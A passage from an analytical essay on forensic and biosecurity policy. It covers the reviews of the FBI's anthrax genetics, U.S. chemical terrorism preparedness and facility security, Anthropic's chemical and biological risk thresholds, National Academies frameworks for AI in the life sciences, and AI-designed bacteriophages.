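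Whether a match proves that a flask was the source, or is only consistent with it, depends on how often a match would occur by coincidence. Suppose that, based on other evidence, a flask has a 1% chance of being the source, and that the true source would always match. The table uses invented figures to show how much a match should raise that 1%.

| Chance that an unrelated source would also match | How much more likely a match is if the flask is the source | Probability that the flask is the source, after a match |
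|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 9% |

The result is "consistent with" the flask in every row, but it is strong evidence only in the top row. The committee's main criticisms concern the figure in the left-hand column, which the FBI had not established. According to the National Research Council, some of the mutations might have arisen independently in different laboratories (parallel evolution), and investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. The collection of comparison samples also had weaknesses, because the FBI's instructions were too imprecise to ensure that every laboratory prepared its samples the same way. Estimating how rare a combination of mutations is requires a collection that reliably represents the other possible sources.

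The committee also had trouble finding out what the FBI had concluded. The bureau had not given the committee its scientific conclusions in writing, and what its officials said in presentations differed from what the Justice Department had published. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) recounts that the FBI offered more material only after seeing the draft report in a security review in October 2010. This material included tests on samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some samples gave inconsistent signs of Ames DNA, but nobody could grow anthrax from them. The committee had seen no classified documents and recommended a fuller review. The overseas results are weak evidence for another source, but a defence lawyer would have raised them at a trial.

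The committee's chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the FBI's evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee's findings did not mean that the FBI had the wrong man.

### The Justice Department's reply

The government did not dispute the central finding. The Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* said that science alone rarely solves a case and that "the totality of the investigative process" had decided this one. It noted that the committee had not examined the evidence from traditional detective work. It also said that the genetics had given investigators "a critical lead" on where to concentrate.

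This is logically right, because separate pieces of evidence can add up to proof even when none is enough alone. If two findings are each ten times as likely when a suspect is guilty as when the suspect is innocent, then the two together are a hundred times as likely.

That multiplication works only if the findings are independent, but the Department of Justice described the scientific and traditional investigations as "mutually reinforcing", with each helping to direct the other. This is a sensible way to find a suspect, but it makes the combined evidence harder to weigh. If a genetic match leads detectives to the people who worked with a flask, learning that their suspect worked with it adds nothing. Evidence about a suspect's movements or behaviour might add a lot, though investigators who look hard at a small group are also more likely to find something odd about one of them. The committee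 could not judge the strength of the whole case because it had not seen the rest of the evidence, and there was never a trial, which might have settled the question.

The reply also claimed less than the case summary had a year earlier. Leads help detectives decide where to look, and can be useful even if they are often wrong. Calling something "direct evidence" of the parent material is a claim about what happened, and the committee had found weaker scientific support for that claim than the department had stated.

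### The 2014 audit and what changed

Three years later, Congress's auditor, GAO, reviewed the genetic tests in *Anthrax* (2014). GAO examined only whether the tests were sound and how the FBI had interpreted the results statistically, and took no position on whether the FBI had reached the right conclusion. A committee of the American Statistical Association helped with the statistics, according to Amstat News' *GAO to FBI*.

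GAO found that the tests, which four contractors had developed, were generally valid and met the FBI's own criteria. But it also found that the FBI had no common framework, so each contractor worked differently. One skipped verification, in which a laboratory checks that a test meets its user's requirements, such as accuracy.

None of the contractors had worked out the level of statistical confidence that their validation results supported. For example, if a laboratory runs a test on 30 samples that it knows lack a mutation and gets no false alarms, it has good reason to think the false alarm rate is below 10%, because a test with a 10% rate would get this result only about 4% of the time. But the result does not show that the rate is zero.

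GAO also compared the FBI's approach with six features of a good statistical framework and found that the FBI could have done better on three. The FBI had not rigorously controlled its sampling, a criticism the committee had also made about the comparison samples. It also had not provided measures of uncertainty for its evidence or fully explained in its research how the mutations arise.

Without that explanation, nobody can say how rare a match on four mutations is. If each mutation turned up in one unrelated sample in ten, and the four were independent, one unrelated sample in 10,000 would have all four. If the same conditions tended to produce all four together, the figure could be as high as one in ten. The first figure would make the match stronger than the top row of the earlier table, while the second would put it in the bottom row. GAO thought scientists still did not understand the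 subject well enough in 2014, and that the research DHS was then funding might take several more years.

Both sets of reviewers wanted investigators to have validated methods ready before an attack. The National Research Council praised the effort put into the tests but found that they took a long time to develop and validate, which slowed the investigation. It also thought newer DNA sequencing could have helped. The vice chair, David Relman, said sequencing could have either strengthened or weakened the link to the flask. The National Academies added that officials should tell the public clearly what forensic science can and cannot establish.

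GAO recommended that the FBI adopt a framework for validating tests at the start of any future investigation, and a statistical framework covering every stage from planning to interpretation. The FBI agreed, and GAO has since marked both recommendations as implemented. Validation has changed substantially, because a national laboratory for biological forensics now checks such tests against an international standard before investigators use them on a case. The FBI also created a post for a senior statistician, who would still have to build the statistical framework GAO had asked for. GAO accepted this as meeting "the spirit" of its recommendation.

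## Chemical terrorism and what AI changes

Terrorist groups have caused more harm with chemical agents than with biological or radiological ones, according to the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024). Anthropic still ranks biological weapons as the greater risk from AI, and nearly all the weapons-related tests in its February 2026 risk report concern biology. Both positions can be right, because the National Academies described past attacks, while Anthropic is worried about a rare event much larger than any of them.

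### The 2024 review

In its defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to request the study from the National Academies. Mauroni's *Addressing Chemical Terrorism* notes that it was the last of three such reviews, after one on bioterrorism and one on radiological and nuclear terrorism.

The committee read the government's strategy documents, from national strategies down to those of single agencies, and heard briefings from officials. It assessed whether these strategies would help the government identify chemical threats, prevent or counter them, and respond to an attack. For each task, it described what a good strategy would contain and then looked for gaps. It considered non-state attackers, including any with a state's help. Because it was reviewing plans, it did not give a probability of an attack. It recommended that the Department of Defense carry out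 its own risk assessments.

Between 1990 and 2017, people attempted or carried out chemical terrorism in 47 countries and used chemicals as weapons in 34 of them. No attack in the United States has come close to the worst ones abroad, and most publicly reported American plots from the 1970s to the mid-2010s came to nothing. The National Academies concluded that the FBI and its partners had been effective at finding and stopping most domestic plots, but warned that the number of attacks does not directly measure how well the intelligence agencies are doing. A decade without attacks could mean that the police stopped every plot or that hardly anyone was plotting.

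Chemists have made or isolated more than 200 million chemicals and identify roughly nine million more each year. Timothy Shepodd, the committee's co-chair, said in the National Academies' *New Reports Evaluate U.S. Readiness to Prevent, Counter, and Respond to Threats*, "It is impossible to identify and prevent or counter every threat." Several of the recommendations therefore concern people. The committee wanted intelligence agencies to consider suspects beyond the usual ones and to work more closely with technical experts, especially those who understand terrorists' motives. It also advised them not to let their programmes become "technologically deterministic", which presumably means assuming that someone will build a weapon because it is possible.

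On prevention, the committee found that the United States had not explicitly stated how it would punish terrorists who used chemical weapons, although the country had done so for nuclear and biological weapons. The committee asked the National Security Council to consider making such a statement. It also wanted strategies to cover insiders at chemical plants and to encourage companies to replace hazardous chemicals with safer ones, which leaves less to steal or sabotage.

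The country is better prepared to respond, partly because chemical accidents are common. Accidents and natural events involving chemicals killed nearly 100 people and injured almost 2,000 between 2012 and 2022, and the committee judged that first responders generally had adequate tools and training for such events. Their access to information was weaker, because some of the most useful intelligence is classified and the government discontinued two apps for emergency workers in early 2023. The committee praised health and defence agencies for developing treatments for types of injury rather than particular chemicals, since doctors can use such treatments before anyone has identified the substance.

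The committee could not tell whether budgets were large enough because the records lacked detail, particularly for offices that handle both chemical and biological threats. It asked for a clear distinction between the two. It was also concerned that, as the government turned from terrorism towards competition with China and Russia, agencies might cut their work on chemical terrorism just as that rivalry made states more likely to pass weapons or expertise to terrorist groups.

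### Security at chemical facilities

Terrorists have mostly misused chemicals that industry already makes, so prevention depends heavily on the companies that hold them. In 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to regulate the most dangerous sites. The programme worked rather like an AI capability threshold. A facility with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it to DHS, which then decided whether the site was high-risk. High-risk sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards. Officials chose these sites mainly by the chemicals held there, and didn't need to know whether anyone intended to attack them. Unlike an AI company's voluntary framework, the programme had government inspectors, who were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections.

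About 3,200 of the 45,000 chemical facilities in the US counted as high-risk in 2023, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* from September 2026. Congress let the legal authority for the programme regulating their security expire on 28 July 2023. Murray, then in charge of chemical security at CISA, DHS's infrastructure agency, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no such programme for the first time in 15 years. CISA can no longer make companies report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans.

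The 2024 committee urged Congress to revive the programme immediately. The trade publication 3E reported that members of both parties, law enforcement agencies and the main industry groups have supported this. A member of Congress proposed an amendment to a defence bill, but Congress had still not acted when GAO published its findings.

The industry wants its regulator back because companies lost a service they cannot replace. Under the old programme, the government checked their staff and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot access. It vetted about 500,000 people, found 13 on the list, and spent about $500,000 a year. Being on the list does not prove that someone was planning anything, but vetting could justify that spending even if it rarely prevented an attack. If an insider attack would cost $1 billion, the government would break even by preventing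 one every 2,000 years, although this leaves out what the companies spent.

GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary vetting. DHS refused in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. It then asked GAO to record the recommendation as implemented, arguing that its existing advice to companies was sufficient. GAO disagreed, because companies cannot learn from advice who is on the watchlist.

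The voluntary help has shrunk as well. CISA had 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later, and it has stopped most of its on-site assessments. It finished a draft risk assessment of the chemical industry in February 2025 but has put it on hold while the administration reviews the policy behind it. Its last documented risk assessment dates from 2015. The risk has probably risen, but the size of the increase is unknown because CISA has not studied how the end of the programme affected security, and GAO found the old inspection data too unreliable to use.

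### What AI might add

The committee thought a good prevention strategy should keep terrorists from getting raw materials, the technology to produce or deliver a weapon, and information. Of these, a chatbot can directly supply only information. If AI makes expert advice easier to get, controls on materials and technology become more important, and the loss of the main federal programme for securing chemicals comes at a bad time.

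AI can also help design toxic chemicals. The National Academies named it among several technologies that make new toxic chemicals easier to discover, for good or bad purposes. In 2022, drug discovery scientists warned that AI software for designing medicines could also design toxic molecules.

The usual reply, as with biological designs, is that a design on a computer is not a usable weapon, and this is a good reply for small groups. The committee noted that the technical barriers to producing some chemicals are high in practice, and sometimes extremely high. Terrorists also don't seem to lack designs, since they have mostly relied on familiar chemicals.

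This argument is less convincing when applied to governments, which have chemists and laboratories. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic argues that frontier models could speed these up. If the committee was right to worry about expertise leaking from states to terrorists, faster progress in a state programme could eventually help a small group too.

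### Why Anthropic ranks biology first

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three reasons for prioritizing biological weapons over chemical ones. The first is scale. Disease has caused some of the worst catastrophes in history, and Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. At that cost, a 1% yearly chance of a similar event means an expected loss of $160 billion a year.

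Anthropic also argues that attackers would probably need many chemical attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to stop them. Finally, it believes that gaps in knowledge and skill hold back biological attackers and that a model could help fill those gaps, so a resulting catastrophe would be partly attributable to AI.

Radiological and nuclear weapons used to be grouped with chemical and biological weapons under the label CBRN. Anthropic removed them from this analysis because it thinks access to materials limits radiological and nuclear attackers more than knowledge does. It still works on nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy. The distinction is reasonable but a matter of degree. The National Academies described chemicals as ranging from household products to substances that are extremely hard to obtain, and the facility programme existed because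 access to materials matters for chemical weapons too.

The argument from scale fits the historical record better than it may seem to. The table uses invented figures to compare a fairly common chemical attack with a very rare deliberate pandemic over 28 years, the same length as the period the committee examined.

| Event | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one in 28 years |
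|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | 1 in 10 | 50 | 5 | 95% |
| Deliberate pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 | 0.3% |
| Deliberate pandemic, if less likely | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 0.003% |

In the second row, the pandemic is 20 times as dangerous as the chemical attack, yet the historical record would almost certainly contain only chemical attacks. The record would look the same in the third row, where chemical attacks are the bigger problem. Anthropic's ranking therefore depends on a probability that can't be estimated from past attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that it is very uncertain how much AI raises the likelihood of an attack, but argues that the possible damage is large enough to justify acting anyway.

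Anthropic's ranking also reflects the scope of its risk report, which covers only catastrophic risks. A chemical attack that killed 50 people would be a national disaster and the kind of attack the 2024 committee had in mind, but it would fall far below that scale. Anthropic seems to have kept the same order since. The blogger Zvi (2026), reviewing the report's August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the focus on pathogens that could cause a pandemic and called a chemical attack "terrible but a much smaller threat".

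### Whether one threshold can serve both

Anthropic ranks chemical and biological risks differently but uses joint thresholds for them. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Joint thresholds are practical because the same novice might seek help with either kind of weapon, and many of the safeguards are the same, such as training a model to refuse and protecting its weights from theft. A model with strong general scientific ability is also likely to be good at both chemistry and biology.

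The caption of the results table in the February report says the results measure chemical and biological weapons capabilities, but all five kinds of evidence listed are about biology. Anthropic has explained elsewhere that its early tests and safeguards focused on biological weapons because of their possible consequences.

Testing a model only on biology is enough when it scores well, provided the stronger safeguards the developer then applies also cover chemistry. The worst result is that some chemists face restrictions they did not need. A low score, however, does not show whether the model could help with a chemical weapon. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored lower than Anthropic's stronger models and kept only the baseline safeguards. Its scores are reassuring about chemistry only if abilities in biology and chemistry rise together, which a developer could check by testing both and publishing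 the results separately. The National Academies similarly wanted government budgets to list each kind of threat separately, because a combined figure hid what each required.

The problem is greater for CB-2, because Anthropic concluded in February that its best model had not reached that level, and the tests it listed were again all about biology. It is also unclear how the threshold would apply to chemical weapons, because it refers to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. If, as Anthropic believes, chemical attackers would need many separate attacks to cause a catastrophe, it is hard to see how one new chemical weapon could qualify. A separate chemical threshold with a lower level of harm would make more sense, though Anthropic would then have to decide how small an attack its framework should cover.

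Anthropic has since consulted chemical specialists about CB-2. An outside assessment of a later model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold but noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of noticing a serious chemical capability, all three would miss it 42% of the time.

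## The National Academies on biotechnology and AI, 2018 and 2025

The Department of Defense wanted to know which advances in synthetic biology, the deliberate design and alteration of living things, should worry it. The National Academies responded with *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), which ranked possible misuses by how much concern they deserved. The committee, chaired by the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, called its ranking a "snapshot in time", but in March 2025 another committee, with Imperiale as co-chair, applied the same method to AI in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*.

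### Assessing capabilities instead of tools

The 2018 committee assessed capabilities, meaning things that someone could do with a collection of tools. It chose this approach because a single technology, such as gene editing, is not harmful in itself, and an attacker would usually need several together. In *NASEM Report*, an account of the committee's public briefing, Denton (2018) thought this approach might be the most influential part of the work, because much of the earlier literature had dealt with dual-use technologies and research. AI companies later made a similar choice when they tied their thresholds to what a model can do instead of how they built it.

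The committee also considered building its assessment around imagined attacks, much like the red teaming that the 2008 reviewers had recommended to DHS. It saw some value in this, but there were few real cases to learn from, and people can invent so many plots that the work would never be complete. A fixed set of questions that assessors could ask about any capability seemed more practical.

### The four factors

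The questions fall under four headings. Under "usability of the technology", assessors consider how difficult the tools are to use now, how fast they are improving, what obstacles remain and whether another technology would make them more powerful. Commercial demand matters here because a company that makes a process cheaper for medicine usually makes it cheaper for everyone.

Assessors judge a capability's usability as a weapon by asking how many people an attack could affect, how severely, and whether attackers could produce and deliver the weapon. They also ask how predictable the result would be. Attackers who can't tell whether a weapon will work may have to test it first, which takes time and resources.

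The factor "requirements of actors" covers the expertise, resources and size of organisation that an attack would need. The committee warned against assuming that governments always have more of these than individuals, since a lone attacker could be better funded than a group backed by a poor state. It did not consider whether any real person or group met the requirements or wanted to, because doing so would probably have required classified information.

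Potential for mitigation covers defenders' ability to deter or prevent an attack, recognise that one has happened, trace it to the people responsible, and treat the victims. These abilities reinforce one another. A vaccine stockpile, for example, limits the harm from an attack and may also deter attackers. The committee collected little data on American defences, so it described its judgments on this factor as illustrations.

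In terms of the DHS risk equation, the four factors mostly address whether an attempt would succeed and how bad the consequences would be. Deterrence affects the chance of an attempt, but nobody can estimate that chance without knowing who wants to attack. The committee was therefore right to call its result a level of concern rather than a level of risk.

### From four factors to a level of concern

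The committee compared the capabilities on one factor at a time. Members drew a line from low to high and placed the first capability on it. They then discussed whether the second belonged above or below the first, and continued until they had placed every capability. They showed each capability as a bar, which was wider if there was more uncertainty or more variety among the cases it covered. One bar was so wide that the committee split the capability into two and assessed them separately.

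Members then divided the line into five bands, from low to high. After doing this for all four factors, they considered the factors together and judged the overall concern about each capability relative to the others. They used no weights or numerical scores. "Medium" on one factor did not have to mean the same as "medium" on another, and nobody could calculate the final judgment from the four bands.

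The National Academies had a good reason for this apparent vagueness, since the factors overlap. A project that needs a large laboratory is harder for attackers to carry out and easier for the authorities to notice. The need for a large laboratory therefore lowers concern under two headings, and an assessor who added up the scores would count it twice.

Adding scores can also hide a factor that should be decisive. The table shows scores for two imaginary capabilities, where 5 means the most concern.

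| Capability | Usability of the technology | Usability as a weapon | Requirements of actors | Potential for mitigation | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 125 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 192 |

Adding the scores ranks P first, even though P is almost useless as a weapon. Ranking Q first seems right, and multiplying the scores does that, but it counts a score of 4 as exactly twice a score of 2, and the experts may not have meant their scores that precisely. The committee thought a future user could try a multiplicative model but warned that it would add a lot of complexity.

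The InterAcademy Partnership (2020), a global network of science academies, described the same trade-off in work on the Biological Weapons Convention. Qualitative methods are flexible, while quantitative ones offer "a perception of rigor" but need far more data. DHS's bioterrorism model had shown that this perception can easily mislead, because its detailed rankings depended on experts' guesses about what terrorists would choose. The 2018 committee lacked the data for a good quantitative model, so it was sensible not to build one.

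However, outsiders cannot check the ranking by repeating a calculation, and a different group of experts might judge the same evidence differently. Like DHS's normalized results, the ranking would stay the same if every capability became twice as worrying. The committee recognised that a new and much more worrying capability would force assessors to extend the scale or move everything else down it. It suggested that future users could give the lowest capability on each factor a 0 and the highest a 100, but those scores would still be relative.

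The committee also left out the benefits of synthetic biology. According to Denton, one reason its members gave was that they did not intend to curtail legitimate research. That is understandable, but officials deciding whether to restrict something need to know what benefits would be lost. The InterAcademy Partnership found many methods for assessing the risks of scientific advances but no comparable methods for assessing the benefits.

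### What AI adds

The 2025 study began with an October 2023 executive order on AI, in which President Biden called for an assessment of how AI might increase or reduce biological risks. The Department of Defense funded the study, and the sponsors told the committee they wanted a balanced account of both effects. The committee looked at biological design tools, which it called AI-enabled biological tools, and at whether they could help someone design an agent that spreads from person to person.

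The committee used the symbol ∆AI, in which delta stands for change, for the capability that AI adds. If scientists can already do something without AI, their ability to do it is not part of ∆AI, although AI may let them do it faster or better. This is the same idea as uplift, applied to stages of scientific work. The committee did not quantify ∆AI or run experiments to measure it.

The stages come from the design-build-test-learn cycle, which engineers of biological systems repeat until a design works. Suppose a company wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. Its scientists design a version on a computer, build it by having cells produce it, and test it on dirty fabric. They learn from the results and design a better one. The 2018 committee had used a shorter cycle, design-build-test, to work out where in the process each technology helped.

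The National Academies concluded that AI helps scientists most when they are looking for ideas and designing. It can also help them learn from test results, which can then be used to improve the models. But AI does not necessarily make a design easier to produce physically, and scientists still need experiments to find out whether it works.

AI can save laboratory time as well as design time if it produces better designs that need fewer rounds of testing. Suppose that each round of the enzyme project takes two weeks of design and six weeks in the laboratory, and that the company needs five rounds, or 40 weeks in all. If AI makes design instant, the project still takes 30 weeks. If AI also improves the designs so that two rounds are enough, the project takes 12 weeks, and 18 of the 28 weeks saved are laboratory time. The committee allowed for this possibility when it wrote that tools that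 reduced or removed the need for testing would be a significant development, as would better automated laboratories.

The committee concluded that available tools could already design biomolecules such as toxins, but that the harm would probably be local. These tools might also model some features of existing pathogens related to virulence, though a lack of data and the complexity of biology limited them. No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It thought developments leading to this capability would be the most serious way for AI to add to the risk of an epidemic or pandemic.

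### The if-then strategy

The committee expected these conclusions, which described the tools of late 2024 and early 2025, to go out of date. It therefore recommended an "if-then" strategy, similar to the if-then rules that AI companies use. The Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, would watch for certain developments and take a closer look whenever one occurred.

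The first thing to watch is data. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment and placed in a public database, and it could not have been built when it was without them. Biological data are usually slow and laborious to produce, so a large new dataset can be an early sign that a new AI capability may follow.

Under the committee's approach, if someone assembles dataset X, agencies should monitor for capability Y, and if a model acquires that capability, they should watch for output Z. In one example, if good data linking the genomes of viruses to the way diseases spread became available, agencies should check for new models of transmissibility. The committee suggested that agencies could evaluate tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the results cannot cause harm.

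Agencies would also set thresholds, and when a capability passed one, they would assess the risk and consider how to reduce it. The committee reused the four factors from 2018 for that assessment. An agency would have to ask whether the AI worked, whether people could use the new capability as a weapon, what they would need to do so, and how well the country could respond.

Reaching the committee's threshold first leads to an investigation, rather than to the stronger safeguards that companies normally require once a model reaches a capability threshold. A false alarm takes up only some officials' time, so agencies can set this kind of threshold low. Suppose an assessment costs $1 million and has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing $10 billion of harm. Although 999 out of 1,000 such assessments would prevent nothing, each is worth $10 million on average.

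The committee preferred this to restricting tools in advance because restrictions can hinder people trying to protect the public. The National Academies cited researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 to develop an mpox vaccine. The developers had planned to stop people from designing certain viral sequences through the tool's online interface, and the vaccine researchers waited several weeks for access. The committee also warned that training a model without data on dangerous organisms could make it worse at designing vaccines. It asked policymakers to distinguish capability from intent.

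*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, defended the strategy on similar grounds. It argued for monitoring observable signs rather than trying to predict which capabilities might emerge and restricting them in advance.

The committee gave examples of the strategy's triggers but left agencies to set the exact thresholds. This would be difficult for data because, as the committee acknowledged, nobody has a method for working out how much data a model needs. The committee also urged the government to fund large, well-organised and publicly available biological datasets, because good data would help medicine and keep American science competitive. Funding these datasets is compatible with monitoring for triggers, but it means that some of the warning signs would come from the government's own programmes. Agencies would need to distinguish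 a worrying dataset from the many useful ones they had paid for.

### A test after six months

In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released a paper on AI-designed bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. The team hoped that these viruses could eventually help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The journal *Science* published the work in August 2026.

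The scientists used Evo, a family of AI models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists* that the models were trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages. The team used a well-studied phage as a template and had the models write complete genomes. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, which could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the original phage.

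Independent scientists took the result seriously. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, said the data were of excellent quality. In the *New York Times*, the synthetic biologist Patrick Cai called the work "an important milestone", and Zimmer (2026) explained that the new viruses posed no threat to people because they all resembled a natural virus that infects only bacteria.

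One trigger the committee gave agencies for assessing the risk of weapons development was whether AI models "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". A replication-competent virus can copy itself in the cells it infects, and the 16 phages clearly met that part of the test.

It is less clear whether the viruses were novel. Their genomes do not occur in nature, but Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* that they are more than 90% similar to those of known phages. Even so, the viruses seem novel enough to meet the trigger, because an AI model also wrote each genome from beginning to end. Someone defending the committee's finding could fairly say that a variation on a template is not a virus designed from scratch, but the trigger required only a novel virus.

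"Predictably" is the hardest word to apply. About one design in 20 worked, so any particular design would probably fail, but a team that tested hundreds could expect some successes. The committee did not specify a success rate, so a reader could reasonably argue that the word applies or that it doesn't.

The trigger was probably met. Even if it was not, the result came close enough that agencies should have carried out the assessment, since an unnecessary one would do little harm. They also had good reason to start in September 2025 rather than wait for publication in *Science*, because peer review and publication took another 11 months, during which other people could work with the open-source model.

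The phages themselves would rank very low on usability as a weapon because they infect only bacteria, and it took a specialist team to design and test them. The more important question is whether the same approach would work for viruses that infect people. Evo's developers had deliberately left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article by two engineers that the vaccine alliance Gavi republished, noted that one of the models, Evo 2, performed poorly on proteins from human viruses and that a DNA sequence on a computer is still several steps away from a real threat. An agency that applied the four factors might well have concluded that the immediate danger was small and that it should keep watching.

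The result partly supports the committee's theory that a model's capability depends on its training data. The models could design phages after training on a huge number of phage genomes, and Evo 2 did badly on the human viruses that its developers had excluded from its training data.

The strategy worked less well as a practical warning system. The committee's examples of datasets to watch concerned how severe diseases are and how they spread, but the phage models had learned from genomes, which scientists have collected for decades for ordinary research. An agency that watched only the kinds of data in the examples would not have learned of the capability until the paper came out. The committee had intended its examples only as a starting point, but the case shows how hard it is to know in advance which data will matter.

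### Whether the report was too reassuring

Some of the committee's findings now look too confident. The National Academies stated in the summary that no tool could design a virus from scratch and that no suitable training data were known to exist. Fuller (2025) repeated both statements in the official news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, with no exception for viruses that infect bacteria (phages). Six months later a team had designed working phages, and most of the genomes it used were presumably available while the committee was writing.

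The committee's task concerned epidemics and pandemics, so by "virus" it probably meant one that could infect people. The conclusion in the chapter behind the summary is narrower. It concerns designing and building agents with epidemic or pandemic potential, and the phage work does not contradict it. The mistake was therefore mostly one of wording, but it matters because far more people read a summary or a news release than the chapter.

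When the report came out, the committee's other co-chair, Lynda Stuart, said that agencies should assess the risks continuously because AI was advancing so quickly. The if-then strategy also suggests that the committee did not expect its findings to last.

Some readers nevertheless took the findings as general reassurance. Alexander Titus, who served on the committee, called the report a "reality check" in The Connected Ideas Project's *The Real Risks, and Real Promise, of AI in Biotech* and wrote that people often overstate the risks of AI relative to its limitations. He described the design of a functional, novel virus as far beyond current AI, which implied a long wait, but functional phages designed with AI came about half a year later. His point that AI does little to remove the difficulties of building and testing a design holds up better, since the phage team still had to do extensive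 laboratory work.

The finding also kept circulating after it needed a qualification. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a later post from the same University of Virginia blog, summarised the committee's assessment in February 2026 as a guide to current capabilities and repeated the statement that no available tool could design a functional new virus. It did not mention the phages, whose designers had released their paper five months earlier. The 2018 committee's phrase "snapshot in time" would be a useful label for any finding of this kind.

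A more serious complaint is about how governments responded to the advice. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, public health researchers at Johns Hopkins University, wrote a commentary to accompany the *Science* paper. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* quotes them as warning that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not". They praised the exclusion of human viruses from the training data but doubted that every developer would be so careful. Hanke told Zimmer that governments and scientific organisations had been slow to develop guardrails. These criticisms don't show that the committee's strategy was wrong. A warning system is only useful if an agency runs it, and the National Academies can only recommend that one does.

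The phage team advised anyone designing whole genomes to consult security specialists throughout the project, according to 张 (2026) in *AI首次从零生成功能性病毒，此类技术带来的生物安全问题不容忽视*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper. The team also thought people could adapt existing safety frameworks to the new field. The 2018 framework is a good candidate because assessors can apply its questions to a capability the framework's creators had not foreseen.

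### Whether it was too narrow

The committee left general chatbots out of its study, except to consider how people might later use them to operate biological tools. Much of the public worry about AI and biological weapons concerns these chatbots, but the report contains little about whether AI could help a novice.

The National Academies could reply that the study's task was about tools trained on biological data, and that chatbots need different evidence. A committee can assess what a design tool can do by reviewing published research and test results, but researchers have to run trials with people to learn whether a chatbot helps a beginner, because that depends on how the beginner uses it. A single committee covering both in a few months might not have done either well.

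That reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because the two kinds of AI are becoming harder to separate. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who studies biosecurity, told Pappas that future AI agents might be able to coach non-experts in the details of biological design. In the 2018 framework, a design tool mostly changes the usability of the technology, while a system that coaches well changes the requirements of actors. If one system does both, assessors who consider each change separately could find both modest and miss a larger combined effect. The 2018 committee anticipated this problem in general terms when it asked assessors to look for synergy between technologies.

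The committee also limited its study to what the tools could do, so officials who want to estimate risk have to combine its findings with intelligence that only the government has. They are supposed to do this under the if-then strategy, since each assessment should use realistic threat models.

### Whether to watch data or restrict it

The committee proposed monitoring sensitive data, but some researchers want to control access to it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported in February that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a framework for governing certain biological data much like sensitive health records. Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed a tiered system in which most data would stay open and only the information most relevant to making pathogens more dangerous would face tight restrictions. They compare this system to the rules that confine work on the most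 dangerous pathogens to high-security laboratories.

The best argument for controls is that nobody can recall data once it is on the open internet. If agencies start monitoring only after a worrying dataset appears, they may get an early warning of a capability they can no longer prevent. Monitoring works better when agencies can respond usefully to a warning, such as by strengthening the screening of DNA orders or preparing vaccines.

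But the same data can help scientists develop those vaccines, and the mpox case suggests that even a well-meant restriction can delay their work. The harm depends on how much data falls in the top tier. Restricting a small amount and giving approved researchers quick access would probably do little damage, while a broad rule could slow much infectious disease research. The committee suggested weighing the risks and benefits of such research but did not work out how.

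Both approaches assume that people can identify the data that lead to a dangerous capability. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, told Pappas that scientists do not yet know how training data translate into what a model can do. A model might need specific data on one group of viruses, in which case agencies can watch or restrict the relevant datasets. It might instead generalise from a broad collection of genomes. A dangerous capability could then emerge from data that nobody thought to watch, and agencies would have to rely much more on testing the models themselves.

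Berke was also unsure whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would lead to a much stronger ability in six months, a year or longer. An if-then strategy needs at least a rough estimate, because the time between the "if" and the danger is the time agencies have to respond. The phage paper took 11 months to go from first release to journal publication. To Berke, American lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

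## Trials that measure how much AI helps

The National Academies' 2025 report left open whether general chatbots help beginners. Several groups have run trials on this question since 2023, first with written plans and later in laboratories. By 2025, people with a chatbot were writing much better plans than people without one. In the laboratory, the difference has so far been small and uncertain.

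### How an uplift trial works

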